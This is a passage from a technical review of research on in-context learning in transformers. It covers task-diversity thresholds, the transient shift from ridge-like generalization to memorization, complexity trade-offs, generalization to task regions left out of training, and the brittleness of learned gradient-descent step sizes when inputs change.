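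Carroll and colleagues recorded the model's predictions on the same 512 prompts from that task about 2,200 times during each run. Each prompt has 16 predictions, so each snapshot is a list of 8,192 numbers, or a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A training run is a path through that space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points vary most. The second strongest direction lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge, although they had not included either predictor in the analysis.

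They then plotted the models' paths along the two strongest directions. Models with few training tasks went straight to dMMSE. With more tasks, the path bent further towards ridge before turning to dMMSE. Models with up to 128 tasks ended at dMMSE, those with 182 or 256 ended between the two, and those with 362 or more went to ridge and stayed there. The turn also came later with more tasks. Error on new tasks was lowest after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks, 14,700 with 128 and 29,700 with 256.

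The plot captures only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions, and Carroll and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can produce curved paths from purely random drift. They trust the bend because it coincides with the low point in the error on new tasks. The plotted predictions come from a familiar task, so the detour through ridge affects familiar prompts too. It shows mostly in predictions made after two to four examples, where ridge and dMMSE disagree most.

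### A trade-off between loss and complexity

We'd expect the models to end up at dMMSE, which has the lower training loss, but it's harder to explain why they approach ridge first. Panwar and colleagues suggested a bias towards simple solutions, but a fixed bias doesn't explain why the models later leave the simple solution. Carroll and colleagues propose that simplicity matters less, and accuracy more, as training goes on.

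They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is roughly the number of weights a solution depends on. To estimate it, they make many small random changes to the trained weights and measure the average rise in loss. The coefficient is low if the loss rises little, because the solution works with many different weight settings, and high if the solution needs many of its weights to be close to their exact values. A network that stores a long list of vectors should have a high coefficient, since damage to any stored vector reduces accuracy somewhat.

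The theory behind the coefficient, called singular learning theory, describes Bayesian inference over a network's weights. One starts with a prior over all possible weights and updates it on n training samples. The posterior then favors the solution for which this sum is smallest, leaving out lesser terms:

n × L + λ × log n

Here L is the solution's loss and λ is its local learning coefficient. The first term grows in proportion to the amount of data, and the second grows much more slowly. A simple solution can therefore win at first, but any solution with a lower loss eventually overtakes it.

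Some invented numbers show how this produces both transience and a threshold:

1. Suppose dMMSE's loss is 0.01 lower than ridge's and its coefficient is 50 higher. Ridge wins until 0.01 × n exceeds 50 × log n, at about 54,500 samples. After that dMMSE wins.
2. Now make the list of tasks longer. dMMSE's advantage in loss shrinks and its complexity grows. If the advantage in loss falls to 0.001 and the extra coefficient rises to 100, the crossover comes at about 1.4 million samples, 26 times later.
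3. Stop both runs after 500,000 samples. The network with the shorter list has passed through ridge and ended at dMMSE, while the one with the longer list is still at ridge.

If you compare only the finished networks, you see a threshold in the number of tasks. You have to follow the first network through training to see transience. With a very short list of tasks, dMMSE is both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should not push the network toward ridge at all.

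The measurements partly support this explanation. The coefficient of the models that ended at dMMSE rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the ridge solution's coefficient at around the number where transience began. But beyond 32 tasks it stopped rising, even though a longer list of tasks should take more storage. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate dMMSE incompletely. Above the threshold, they couldn't measure dMMSE's coefficient because no network reached dMMSE. During training, the coefficient for some of the shorter lists jumped around the time the models switched from generalizing to memorizing, but there was no clear jump for the longer lists.

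The larger gap is that the theory is about Bayesian inference, but transformers train by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues use the theory as a qualitative guide to what should happen and say that the actual principle is still unknown. The trade-off as they state it also can't explain grokking, which happens in the reverse order. In grokking, a network learning modular arithmetic first memorizes its training examples and later finds a simpler, general method.

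### A formula that predicts the switch

Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar trade-off to make numerical predictions for regression and two other problems. In the urn problem, each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the model predicts the next draw from the earlier ones. The memorizing predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from, while the generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count. In classification, the model labels a noisy version of an item that appeared earlier in the prompt. The memorizing predictor uses the label learned in training, and the generalizing predictor copies the label from the best-matching items in the prompt.

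To place a model between the two predictors, they define a relative distance:

relative distance = ½ × [1 + (distance to generalizing − distance to memorizing) / distance between the two predictors]

The measure of the model's behavior is 0 if its outputs match the generalizing predictor's and 1 if they match the memorizing predictor's. In all three problems, this measure fell as the number of tasks increased at a fixed training length. With an intermediate number of tasks, it started low and rose as training continued.

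Their formula gives the odds that training favors the memorizing predictor over the generalizing one:

log odds = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each complexity by writing the predictor as a program, adding any data it needs (such as the list of tasks), and compressing the result as far as standard tools can. They fit three parameters, γ, α and β, to the transformers' outputs. γ scales the evidence from training, α controls how quickly the effect of additional steps diminishes, and β sets the weight given to complexity.

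The log odds translate into a probability for the memorizing predictor, which is its weight in the average of the two predictors' outputs.

For each version of a problem, they fitted the parameters on 80% of the combinations of training length and number of tasks and kept 20% for testing. The formula fit both parts closely. Across 72 versions, which differed in prompt length, network width and other settings, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs. Its average rate of agreement with the transformers' outputs was 0.92 in classification, and the average rank correlation in the urn problem was 0.97.

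This is impressive for a formula with three parameters, but the test is easier than it sounds. The held-out combinations come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the formula mostly interpolated between known results. The tests also used only prompts from training tasks. In three of the classification versions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing program's size by five to get a good fit, because the formula had underestimated memorization when there were few tasks.

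The formula also predicts how long a model takes to switch. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives the time at which the model is halfway to memorizing:

N* = [log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks raise K_mem and lower ΔL, and both changes increase the fraction in the brackets. The exponent is greater than 1 because each additional step contributes less than the one before. Together, these effects make the time to memorization grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

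The urn experiments supported this. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps on up to 128 urns, 2 million steps on 256 urns, and 10 million steps on 512. With the most urns, the networks moved towards memorization even more slowly than the formula predicts.

This need not conflict with the finding by Raventós and colleagues that the turning point in their small models came later only in proportion to M^0.47, because the two results measure different events. The turning point is when the model begins to move away from ridge, and N* is when it has gone halfway to memorizing. A longer list could greatly slow this movement while delaying its start only slightly.

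### The rival account: two solutions learned at different speeds

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, the outcome depends on whether the copying or the memorizing part of the network learns faster, and no preference for simple solutions is required. Gibson and colleagues found a similar difference in speed in their Markov-chain networks. The circuit for the general solution took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorization slowed as they added chains. So with enough chains, the general solution comes first.

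This explains why the general solution appears early, but not why it later disappears. Once a network copies well, the memorizing part has few errors left to correct. Nguyen and Reddy can make the general solution transient by penalizing the weights of the copying mechanism, which weakens it and allows memorization to take over.

In regression, networks don't seem to need a regularization penalty to switch from generalizing to memorizing. Carroll and colleagues used no explicit regularization, and their networks still moved from ridge, the generalizing solution, to dMMSE, the memorizing one. The difference from Nguyen and Reddy's results probably comes from the problems the networks were trained on. In Nguyen and Reddy's classification problem, copying and memorizing both give the right label, so memorizing would barely lower the loss of a network that already copies well. In regression,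 a network at ridge can still lower its loss by memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues object that accounts based on a copying circuit don't cover every case, since transience also appears in the urn problem, where their one-layer transformer never forms such a circuit. The objection is fair against that particular mechanism but weaker against the general idea that speed matters, which Gibson and colleagues' interventions support.

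The two accounts may be compatible. Wurgaft and colleagues see their formula as describing what drives the competition between circuits. A complex solution may also be slow to learn partly because it is complex. If so, complexity would usually predict which solution a model learns first, except when something else changes the learning speeds.

### Would longer training always end in memorization?

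In both trade-off formulas, the loss term always favors dMMSE and eventually outgrows the complexity term, so both formulas predict that enough training ends in memorization. Raventós and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion for lists above the threshold, where more data moved their models closer to ridge.

This disagreement also underlies a dispute over the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that learning ridge can be approximately Bayesian if the prior favors simple predictors. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference over the weights would eventually abandon ridge, so if a network never does, it is the training process that isn't Bayesian.

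Wurgaft and colleagues say they have refuted the claim of permanence. They argue that Raventós and colleagues looked only at the distance to ridge, which can shrink even as a model drifts towards memorizing. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart, and a model is 10 units from ridge and 14 from dMMSE. After more training, it is 6 from ridge and 8 from dMMSE. It has moved closer to ridge, but its relative distance has risen from 0.3 to 0.4. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the models did move closer to both predictors while the relative distance rose. They infer that these models would probably turn away from ridge eventually, though that might take a very long time.

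The argument about measurement is sound, but the runs don't test the disputed case. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds above 2,000 tasks even for their small model, so they would also expect lists of 256 and 512 tasks to end in memorization. The networks in these runs were different and may have had lower thresholds, but showing that would have taken longer runs than these, which lasted only 100,000 steps.

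The experiments differ widely in how much training they used:

| Experiment | Steps × prompts per step | Total prompts | Longest list with a move towards memorizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues, regression | 100,000 × 128 | 13 million | at least 512 (relative distance) |
| Panwar and colleagues | 500,000 × 64 | 32 million | 2,048 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 150,000 × 1,024 | 154 million | 256 |
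| Raventós and colleagues, base model | 500,000 × up to 1,024 | up to 512 million | 16,384 |
| Wurgaft and colleagues, urns | up to 10 million × 64 | up to 640 million | 512 (longest list in the extended runs) |

Panwar and colleagues saw no forgetting with 4,096 tasks or more. But the base model of Raventós and colleagues, which had fewer layers, still moved towards dMMSE with up to 16,384 tasks when trained on more data. So Panwar and colleagues may have seen no forgetting at 4,096 tasks only because they stopped training too early.

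But training length can't be the whole explanation. Carroll and colleagues used almost five times as many prompts as Panwar and colleagues, yet a much shorter task list was enough to keep their models at ridge. With 256 tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a fifth of the run, which left plenty of time to memorize. Models trained on 362 to 724 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues count as staying at ridge, also reached their lowest error on new tasks early, after 28,000 to 40,000 steps. These models may have started drifting very slowly away from ridge, or their error curves may be so flat that the position of the lowest point means little.

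Carroll and colleagues consider several other reasons why transience might stop, including limited capacity. Their smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part. But 256 tasks with 8 numbers each come to only 2,048 numbers, and the main network had 2.65 million weights. Storage alone is unlikely to be the limit there, although comparing the stored tasks with the prompt also takes capacity.

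Another possibility is that the network becomes harder to change as training goes on. In similar transformers, many weights in some parts of the network shrink to almost nothing later in training. Carroll and colleagues saw signs of the same process at roughly the time when networks trained on longer lists would have had to start shifting from ridge to memorization. Those networks might stay at ridge because they are too hard to change by then.

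In some of Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, too, a lower loss for memorizing did not guarantee that the network would memorize fully. At a constant learning rate, the relative distance often levelled off before reaching 1, most clearly with 256 tasks, although their formula predicts that it should keep rising until the model memorizes fully. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the prediction, but the effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared when the learning rate warmed up over the first 500 steps of training but not when it warmed up over the first 5,000.

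Memorization isn't inevitable when the list of tasks is long enough. A network of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of tasks, so at some point its best imitation of dMMSE will be no more accurate than ridge. Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold appears to be a limit of this kind. They compare it to recent findings on diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise. These models generalize early and memorize later, at a time that depends on the size of the dataset. But when the dataset exceeds a limit set by the model, long training no longer leads to overfitting.

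The thresholds measured in regression may or may not already be at that storage limit. The base model of Raventós and colleagues is the best candidate, because more data moved it towards ridge at 2^15 tasks, and a list of that many tasks contains about 262,000 numbers. Carroll and colleagues' models began to stay at ridge at 362 tasks, which looks much too few for a storage limit.

Training for longer may not settle this. Wurgaft and colleagues increased their training budget fivefold when they moved from 256 to 512 urns. If every further doubling needed another factor of five, memorizing 2^15 urns would take over 150 billion steps. That is a crude extrapolation from two budgets in a different problem, but it suggests a general solution could last through any feasible training run without being permanent.

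## Does the general solution reach tasks from a region that training left out?

A model above the task-diversity threshold solves new tasks by something close to ridge regression, but the new tasks in those experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A new Gaussian vector is surrounded by training vectors, so a network could handle it by learning the shape of that distribution, without learning a method that works for any w. Leaving a whole region of tasks out of training is a harder test, because only the general method would still work there.

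### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues tested this with tasks that are vectors w of length 1 in 10 dimensions, which together form the surface of a sphere. They fixed one direction as the pole and drew training tasks evenly from a cap, which contains every w within an angle φ of the pole. A φ of 90° gives half the sphere and 180° gives all of it. They trained 12 transformers, one for each φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each was trained on about 7.4 million prompts, each with a new w, so the supply of tasks was effectively unlimited and only their spread varied. They then tested the transformers on tasks from bands 5° wide at increasing distances from the pole, and measured the squared error of the last prediction in a prompt of 50 examples.

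The average squared error, leaving out noise, equals the squared distance between the true w and the model's estimate. Always answering zero therefore gives an error of 1, and answering as if w pointed in the opposite direction gives 4.

Without noise in the outputs, models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and badly outside it. With wider caps, the error was low and nearly the same at every test angle, including on tasks opposite the pole. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition occurred at about 135°. A second run with new starting weights and newly sampled tasks gave similar results.

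Goddard and colleagues locate the transition by dividing the standard deviation of the error across test angles by the mean error. This ratio drops sharply at the transition because a general method for linear regression has no preferred direction. The ratio measures only how even the errors are, and a model that always answered zero would also have a ratio of zero, so one also has to look at the errors themselves.

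The angle at which the transition occurs doesn't seem to depend on how much of the sphere's surface the training tasks cover. A 120° cap contains 94% of the surface in 10 dimensions but only 75% in 3 dimensions, and the transition came at around 120° in both. It also came at the same angle in networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers. In 10 dimensions, the missing region is a small share of the surface, but its center is 60° away from the nearest training task.

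The angle depends on the kind of problem. It was about 135° when the model had to output only whether w·x was positive. When the model had to predict the outputs of a small neural network with 12 parameters, the angle was about 60° if all the parameters formed one vector on a sphere and about 135° if each layer had its own sphere.

Goddard and colleagues don't derive any of these angles. The trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues proposed might explain part of the pattern. A wider cap gives less information about the task, so a specialized solution lowers the loss by less. Noise makes that information useful for longer in each prompt, which would fit the later transition. It's still unclear why the angle stays at 120° when the number of dimensions changes.

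### What the specialized models gain

Models trained on narrow caps failed on tasks outside them, but on tasks inside the cap they predicted better than least squares when the prompt had few examples. This makes sense because the cap already narrows down the direction of w, so the model needs fewer examples to estimate it. With long prompts, the model trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error didn't fall all the way to zero after 10 noise-free examples.

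Goddard and colleagues say that the models beat "optimal Bayesian solutions" on short prompts, which can't be right for tasks inside the cap. No estimator has a lower average error there than the posterior mean for the cap. The models beat least squares, which ignores the cap.

The specialization was cruder early in training, when a model with a 45° cap had about the same loss as one whose inputs contained only their component along the pole. The 45° model had apparently learned to use only that component, which amounts to assuming that every w points towards the pole. Later it learned to use the other directions too.

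Goddard and colleagues also varied the length of w. They had trained the models only on vectors of length 1, and they tested them on tasks from the same cap with other lengths. Models trained on caps of about 45° or more handled shorter vectors perfectly. An estimator built on the assumption that w has length 1 would make errors on them, because with enough examples it converges to the vector of length 1 nearest to w. For a w of length 0.5, the error would be 0.25.

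They also combined the width of the cap with the number of tasks, which on its own produced the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. They trained 480 models, four for each combination of the 12 angles with 10 list sizes from 4 to 2,048 tasks. The results fell into three regimes:

- With too few tasks, models failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they solved new tasks inside it but not outside.
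- With many tasks from a wide cap, they solved new tasks everywhere.

Success outside the cap depended on both the number of tasks and their spread, since the boundary for success ran diagonally across the grid. Training on many similar tasks is enough for a model to solve other similar tasks, but not tasks on the other side of the sphere.

These results give the size of the errors outside the cap, but not which w the failing models' answers correspond to. A model that consistently answered as if w were the nearest task in the cap would be reverting to its pretraining prior, whereas erratic answers would point to a capability failure.

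### How far a Bayesian estimator can go

Goddard and colleagues compare the transformers with the posterior mean under a uniform prior over the cap. They argue that this estimator can't reach tasks outside the cap, because the prior gives them zero probability. At best, it can choose the vector in the cap closest to the true one.

The claim that the posterior mean always lies in the cap needs correcting. The posterior mean is an average, and an average of different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere. If the cap is the whole sphere, for instance, the estimate before the first example is the zero vector. The posterior mean is only certain to lie in the cap's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of points in the cap. This hull is the part of the solid ball on the pole's side of a flat slice through the cap's rim.

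The difference is largest for a task exactly opposite the pole. The closest point of the convex hull is the center of the flat cut, at a distance of 1 + cos φ. The closest vectors in the cap itself lie on its rim, at a squared distance of 2(1 + cos φ). This gives the following errors for a task opposite the pole in 10 dimensions:

| Half-angle of the cap | Share of the sphere in the cap | Lowest error in the convex hull | Error of the nearest task in the cap |
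|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 2.91 | 3.41 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 0.09 | 0.59 |

The posterior mean would reach the lower figure if the posterior were spread evenly around the rim. With a long prompt, the posterior usually concentrates on the best-fitting task in the cap, so the estimate is close to the rim and the higher figure is more realistic. Either way, the error stays above zero for any cap smaller than the whole sphere, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

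The correction does change which results are impressive. Goddard and colleagues report some generalization from 45° on, well before the transition. Their baseline for tasks near the opposite pole is the nearest task in the cap, but for every cap narrower than 120°, answering zero beats that baseline. A model could therefore beat it by shrinking its answers when a prompt looks unfamiliar, without having learned anything about the missing region.

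Success beyond the transition is much stronger evidence. In the 480-model experiment, a model counted as generalizing if its error near the opposite pole was below 1% of the maximum, or 0.04 on the scale used here. An estimator whose prior is confined to a 120° or 135° cap cannot reach an error that low, even by the more generous figure.

### What the transformers' success implies

Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers succeed outside the cap because they fail to fit the Bayesian solution. This is correct when outputs are noisy, but training barely penalizes the failure. For example, with a 135° cap and a task opposite the pole, a typical prompt of 49 noisy examples is about 10^25 times less probable under the nearest task in the cap than under the task that generated it. Training covers a few million prompts, so it will never include one like this.

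Without noise, ten examples determine w exactly, so a longer prompt from outside the cap has zero probability under every training task, and the posterior is undefined. On long prompts from inside the cap, least squares and the posterior mean are both exactly right. Their training losses differ only during the first 10 examples, where knowing the cap helps. A network can therefore match the Bayesian solution on every long training prompt and still solve tasks that the prior excludes, so "failure to fit" isn't quite the right description.

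Something other than the loss, such as a preference for simple solutions, must therefore determine what a model does with long prompts from the missing region. With wide caps, the model learns a method that works everywhere, but only because the simple method happens to be the right one.

Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would make the transformers' answers Bayesian. A Gaussian prior over the whole space is an obvious candidate for the wide-cap models, since their behavior resembles least squares, but similar predictions don't prove that the priors are the same. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two numbers to estimate and a single observation, x = (1, 1) with y = 1. A Gaussian prior and a prior that favors values near zero both produce a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5). They therefore give the same mean prediction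 for a new input x = (1, −1), although the Gaussian prior produces one cluster of likely outputs there and the other prior produces two.

Aswadi and colleagues recover the prior by having the model continue a prompt with examples it generates, fitting w to the completed sequence, and repeating this many times. The distribution of the fitted values approximates the model's posterior, or its prior if the prompt was empty. They reproduced the task-diversity threshold and transient generalization with this method, but they didn't study caps. The method also needs a model that outputs probabilities to sample from, and the models trained on caps output a single number.

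### Measuring the mismatch between training and test tasks

The angle of a cap measures task diversity on a sphere, but most sets of tasks have no such angle. A more general approach starts from the directions of the training tasks. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove that a one-layer linear attention network can generalize to tasks that had zero probability in training, as long as they lie in the span of the training tasks. This result can't explain why training on narrow caps fails, because even a 15° cap spans all 10 dimensions.

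Letey and colleagues take into account how strongly training tasks use each direction. They draw training and test tasks from Gaussians with mean zero and different covariance matrices, C_train and C_test, which describe how much the tasks vary in each direction. For linear attention, they show that the error on test tasks is the sum of two parts. One doesn't depend on which directions the test tasks favor. The other is their alignment measure:

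misalignment = trace(C_test K) / d

Here d is the dimension, and K is a matrix computed from the number of training tasks, the number and length of the prompts, the noise, and C_train. K gives each direction a weight, which is larger where the training tasks vary less. The misalignment is therefore the variance of the test tasks in each direction multiplied by that direction's weight, averaged over all directions.

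With an unlimited supply of tasks and prompts, the cost of a direction simplifies to

(s / (c + s))²

where c is the variance of the training tasks in that direction and s is an effective noise level that falls as prompts get longer. Suppose half the directions have a training variance of 1.9 and the other half 0.1. If the outputs contain no noise and the prompts have twice as many examples as there are dimensions, s is 0.5. The cost is then 0.04 for the strong directions and 0.69 for the weak ones, so moving all the test tasks from strong to weak directions makes the misalignment 16 times larger. No direction is entirely missing from training in this example.

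Letey and colleagues then tested the measure on an ordinary two-layer transformer with softmax attention, in 20 dimensions. They kept C_train fixed and varied C_test. Across the test distributions, the rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. The measure therefore put the distributions in almost the right order of difficulty, but this correlation doesn't show whether it predicted the size of the errors. A simpler measure, trace(C_test C_train⁻¹), reached 0.96, so most of the ordering comes from how strong each direction is in testing relative to training. A standard measure of similarity between the two matrices had a rank correlation of only 0.39.

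The theory also predicts that when there are few training tasks, concentrating them in the directions that matter most at test time can give a lower error than matching the test distribution, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many badly. The advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration makes the error worse. For a fixed training distribution, the easiest test tasks all lie along its strongest direction, and they are easier on average than new tasks from the training distribution.

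But this measure can't account for the cap results, because a covariance matrix treats w and −w alike, so tasks near the pole and tasks opposite it look equally well covered. For a narrow cap, the opposite pole lies along the strongest training direction, yet the transformers fail there. The measure is useful when some directions are weak in training, but in the cap experiments, training covers one end of a direction and omits the other.

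### A proof of robustness and its conditions

Against these failures stands a proof that transformers can be robust to certain shifts in the task distribution. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, consider a transformer trained on random functions of varying smoothness, where smoother functions are easier to learn from a few examples. The test tasks all have one level of smoothness, β, but their distribution μ may differ from the training distribution π_β for that level. The size of the shift is the chi-squared divergence:

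χ²(μ, π) = average over tasks from π of (μ/π)² − 1

The ratio μ/π is how much more probable a task is at test time than in training. If testing uses only a region that made up 1% of training, the ratio is 100 inside that region and 0 elsewhere, and the divergence is 99. If testing puts any probability on a region that training never sampled, the divergence is infinite.

Their theorem covers every test distribution with a divergence from π_β of at most some finite number κ. For all of these at once, a suitable transformer's expected squared error, not counting noise, is at most

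C × n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where n is the number of examples, d is the dimension of the inputs, and the constant C depends on neither n nor κ. In five dimensions, doubling the number of examples cuts this bound by about a quarter when β = 2 and by about a third when β = 4. The model doesn't need to know β, and Ma and colleagues show that, as long as μ/π_β is bounded, no method can achieve a faster rate, even one that knows the test distribution. A second theorem covers functions that depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. There the number of combinations replaces d, which makes the rate faster.

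The proof rests on a bound with two terms:

error on μ ≤ 4R × √((χ²(μ, π) + 1) × gap) + 2 × (error of the posterior mean on μ)

R bounds the size of the function values, π is the whole training mixture, and the gap is how much worse the transformer does than the posterior mean on the training distribution. A shift in the tasks multiplies the gap, but a large enough transformer with enough training data makes the gap arbitrarily small. The posterior mean learns every task in the training distribution, including rare ones, at the best possible rate.

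The theorem needs several conditions:

- The test tasks must lie within the support of the training distribution, meaning the region to which it gives positive probability.
- The network and the number of training tasks must be large enough. The proof doesn't specify how large, and both have to grow with κ.
- The trained network must be the best fit to its training data among all transformers of its size, which gradient descent may not find.
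- The functions must be bounded, and the inputs and the Gaussian noise must have the same distributions at test time as in training.

The cap experiments violate the theorem's support condition, so the two don't conflict. Robustness in the theorem comes from closely imitating the posterior mean, which can't reach tasks outside the cap. So a transformer trained on a 135° cap generalizes to the rest of the sphere in a way that the proof doesn't describe. Ma and colleagues list a shift in the support as a case where further training on the new tasks may help.

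In simulations, a 24-layer transformer was trained and then tested on functions with some of their random coefficients restricted to the range from 0 to 1, instead of −1 to 1. The error hardly changed at any of the four levels of smoothness. This is a real shift, but training could have produced every test function.

Other theoretical results extend a little further. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a bound in which the loss grows at most linearly with the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. This distance stays finite when the test region is missing from training. The bound is useful for tasks just beyond the edge of a cap but weak for tasks on the far side, so it can't explain errors that are equally low at every angle.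 *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) covers new tasks that a plan can break down into familiar subtasks, but a regression vector from a missing region doesn't differ from the training vectors in that way.

Someone who can choose the training distribution could instead leave no region out. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) study heavy-tailed distributions, which produce extreme tasks more often than a Gaussian does. They find that heavier tails help a model identify the right task after a shift, but the model generalizes less well when training data are limited.

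## What happens when the inputs change?

A prompt can also be unfamiliar because of its x values, even if its w is an ordinary draw from the training distribution. Unusual inputs hardly matter for least squares, which recovers w from any noise-free examples whose inputs point in enough different directions. They matter much more for gradient descent, because a step size that works for inputs of one size can be badly wrong for another. Prompts with unusual inputs are therefore a good test of whether transformers run gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, since we can work out in advance where they should fail if they do.

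### What a learned gradient descent would do

Suppose a network estimates w by gradient descent on the average squared error over the n examples in the prompt, (1/2n) Σ (y_i − w·x_i)², starting from zero. One step of size η gives the estimate

ŵ = (η/n) Σ y_i x_i

For a new input x, the prediction is ŵ·x, or (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i·x). An attention layer can compute this easily, because it only requires taking the dot product of x with each example input x_i and adding up the outputs y_i, weighted by those dot products.

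Suppose the entries of each input are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and there is no noise, so y_i = w·x_i. As the number of examples grows, the average of y_i x_i approaches s²w, so the estimate, which is η times that average, approaches ηs²w. When s = 1, a step size of η = 1 gives exactly w. If the inputs double in size and η stays the same, the estimate becomes 4w. This differs from w by 3w, so its squared error is nine times that of always answering zero.

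Taking more steps can make this worse. Each step multiplies the error in the estimate by 1 − ηs², so k steps multiply it by (1 − ηs²)^k. With η = 0.6 and s = 1, the factor per step is 0.4 and the error shrinks quickly. With s = 2, the factor is −1.4, so every step overshoots w and lands further away on the other side. The procedure converges only if ηs² is below 2, which means s must be below about 1.83 when η = 0.6.

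The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the error from always answering zero:

| Input scale s | One step, η = 1 | Five steps, η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 0.00003 |
| 2 | 9 | 29 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.7 million |

The five-step version performs well on inputs that are 50% too large but fails completely on slightly larger ones, so a mild shift might not reveal the problem. Small inputs cause a less severe failure, in which the estimate stays too close to zero.

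In every row, the objective is the squared error on the examples in the prompt, and its minimum is at the true w for every value of s. Only the optimizer fails, because its step size no longer suits the inputs.

A larger w doesn't cause this problem. The estimate is proportional to the outputs, so a w ten times as long produces an estimate ten times as long, with the same relative error.

### Step sizes that training fixes

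A network could avoid the failure by computing a suitable step size from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues show that a single layer of linear attention can perform one gradient step, but in their construction the step size η is set by the layer's weights, so the prompt can't change it. Their layer also sums over the examples without dividing by their number, so doubling the number of examples has the same effect as doubling η.

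Their construction for deeper networks is more flexible. Most of its layers transform the current input so that one gradient step at the end gives nearly the least-squares answer. The transformation approximates multiplication by

(S Sᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹

where the columns of S are the earlier inputs and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. A matrix that rescales a gradient step in this way, by different amounts in different directions, is called a preconditioner. Since the network computes this one from the prompt, it can adjust to larger inputs. The approximation improves with the number of layers and would be exact with infinitely many.

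With a limited number of layers, the approximation may still hold only for a certain range of inputs. Newton's method, for example, can compute 1/a quickly without dividing. Each step replaces a guess m with m(2 − am), which squares the relative error 1 − am. From a starting guess of 0.6, the relative error for a = 1 goes from 0.4 to 0.16 to 0.03. For a = 4, which corresponds to inputs twice as large, it goes from −1.4 to 1.96 to 3.84. If training fixes the starting guess, Newton's method starts to diverge at the same input scale as gradient descent with η = 0.6.

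These constructions show what a transformer could do, and von Oswald and colleagues also looked for traces of them in trained models. Both constructions need each position in the sequence to contain the previous and current observations as an input-output pair. In trained transformers, a linear readout recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output. This is evidence that trained models carry out the first stage of the construction, but it doesn't show whether later layers use a fixed step size or compute a preconditioner.

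Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) trains one layer of linear attention to a global minimum of the regression loss. This holds from a suitable random start, even though the loss is non-convex. The trained network then predicts about as well as the best linear predictor for the test prompt, even when the true rule isn't linear. It still predicts well under several kinds of shift, but not when the distribution of the inputs changes.

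This follows from the formula for the network's estimate, which is, apart from minor terms, a fixed matrix A multiplied by the average of y_i x_i. The linear model of Lu and colleagues has the same form. If the inputs have covariance Λ, this average approaches Λw, so a plain gradient step gives the wrong answer unless Λ is the identity matrix, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Training corrects for this by making A approximately Λ⁻¹, a preconditioner that suits only the training inputs. When test inputs have a different covariance Λ′, the estimate is roughly Λ⁻¹Λ′w. Doubling the inputs makes Λ′ equal to 4Λ, so the estimate is again 4w.

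Zhang and colleagues show that the one-layer network remains brittle even when the input distribution varies from prompt to prompt during training. If half the training prompts have s = 1 and half have s = 2, with many noise-free examples in each, the single step size with the lowest average loss is 17/65, or about 0.26. It gives an estimate of 1.05w for the large inputs, which is nearly right, but 0.26w for the small ones, where the error is still 55% of what it would be if the network always answered zero. The large inputs affect the step size more because their outputs are larger and squared error gives them more weight.

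### A mesa-optimizer that gets familiar problems wrong

The number 17/65 is the average of s⁴ divided by the average of s⁶, or (1 + 16)/(1 + 64). *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) derives a step size of the same form for a network that predicts the next item in a sequence.

Each sequence starts from a random vector x_1 and follows the rule x_{t+1} = W x_t. W is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers with absolute value 1, so it rotates each coordinate without changing its size. W differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the earlier items. The network is again one layer of linear attention.

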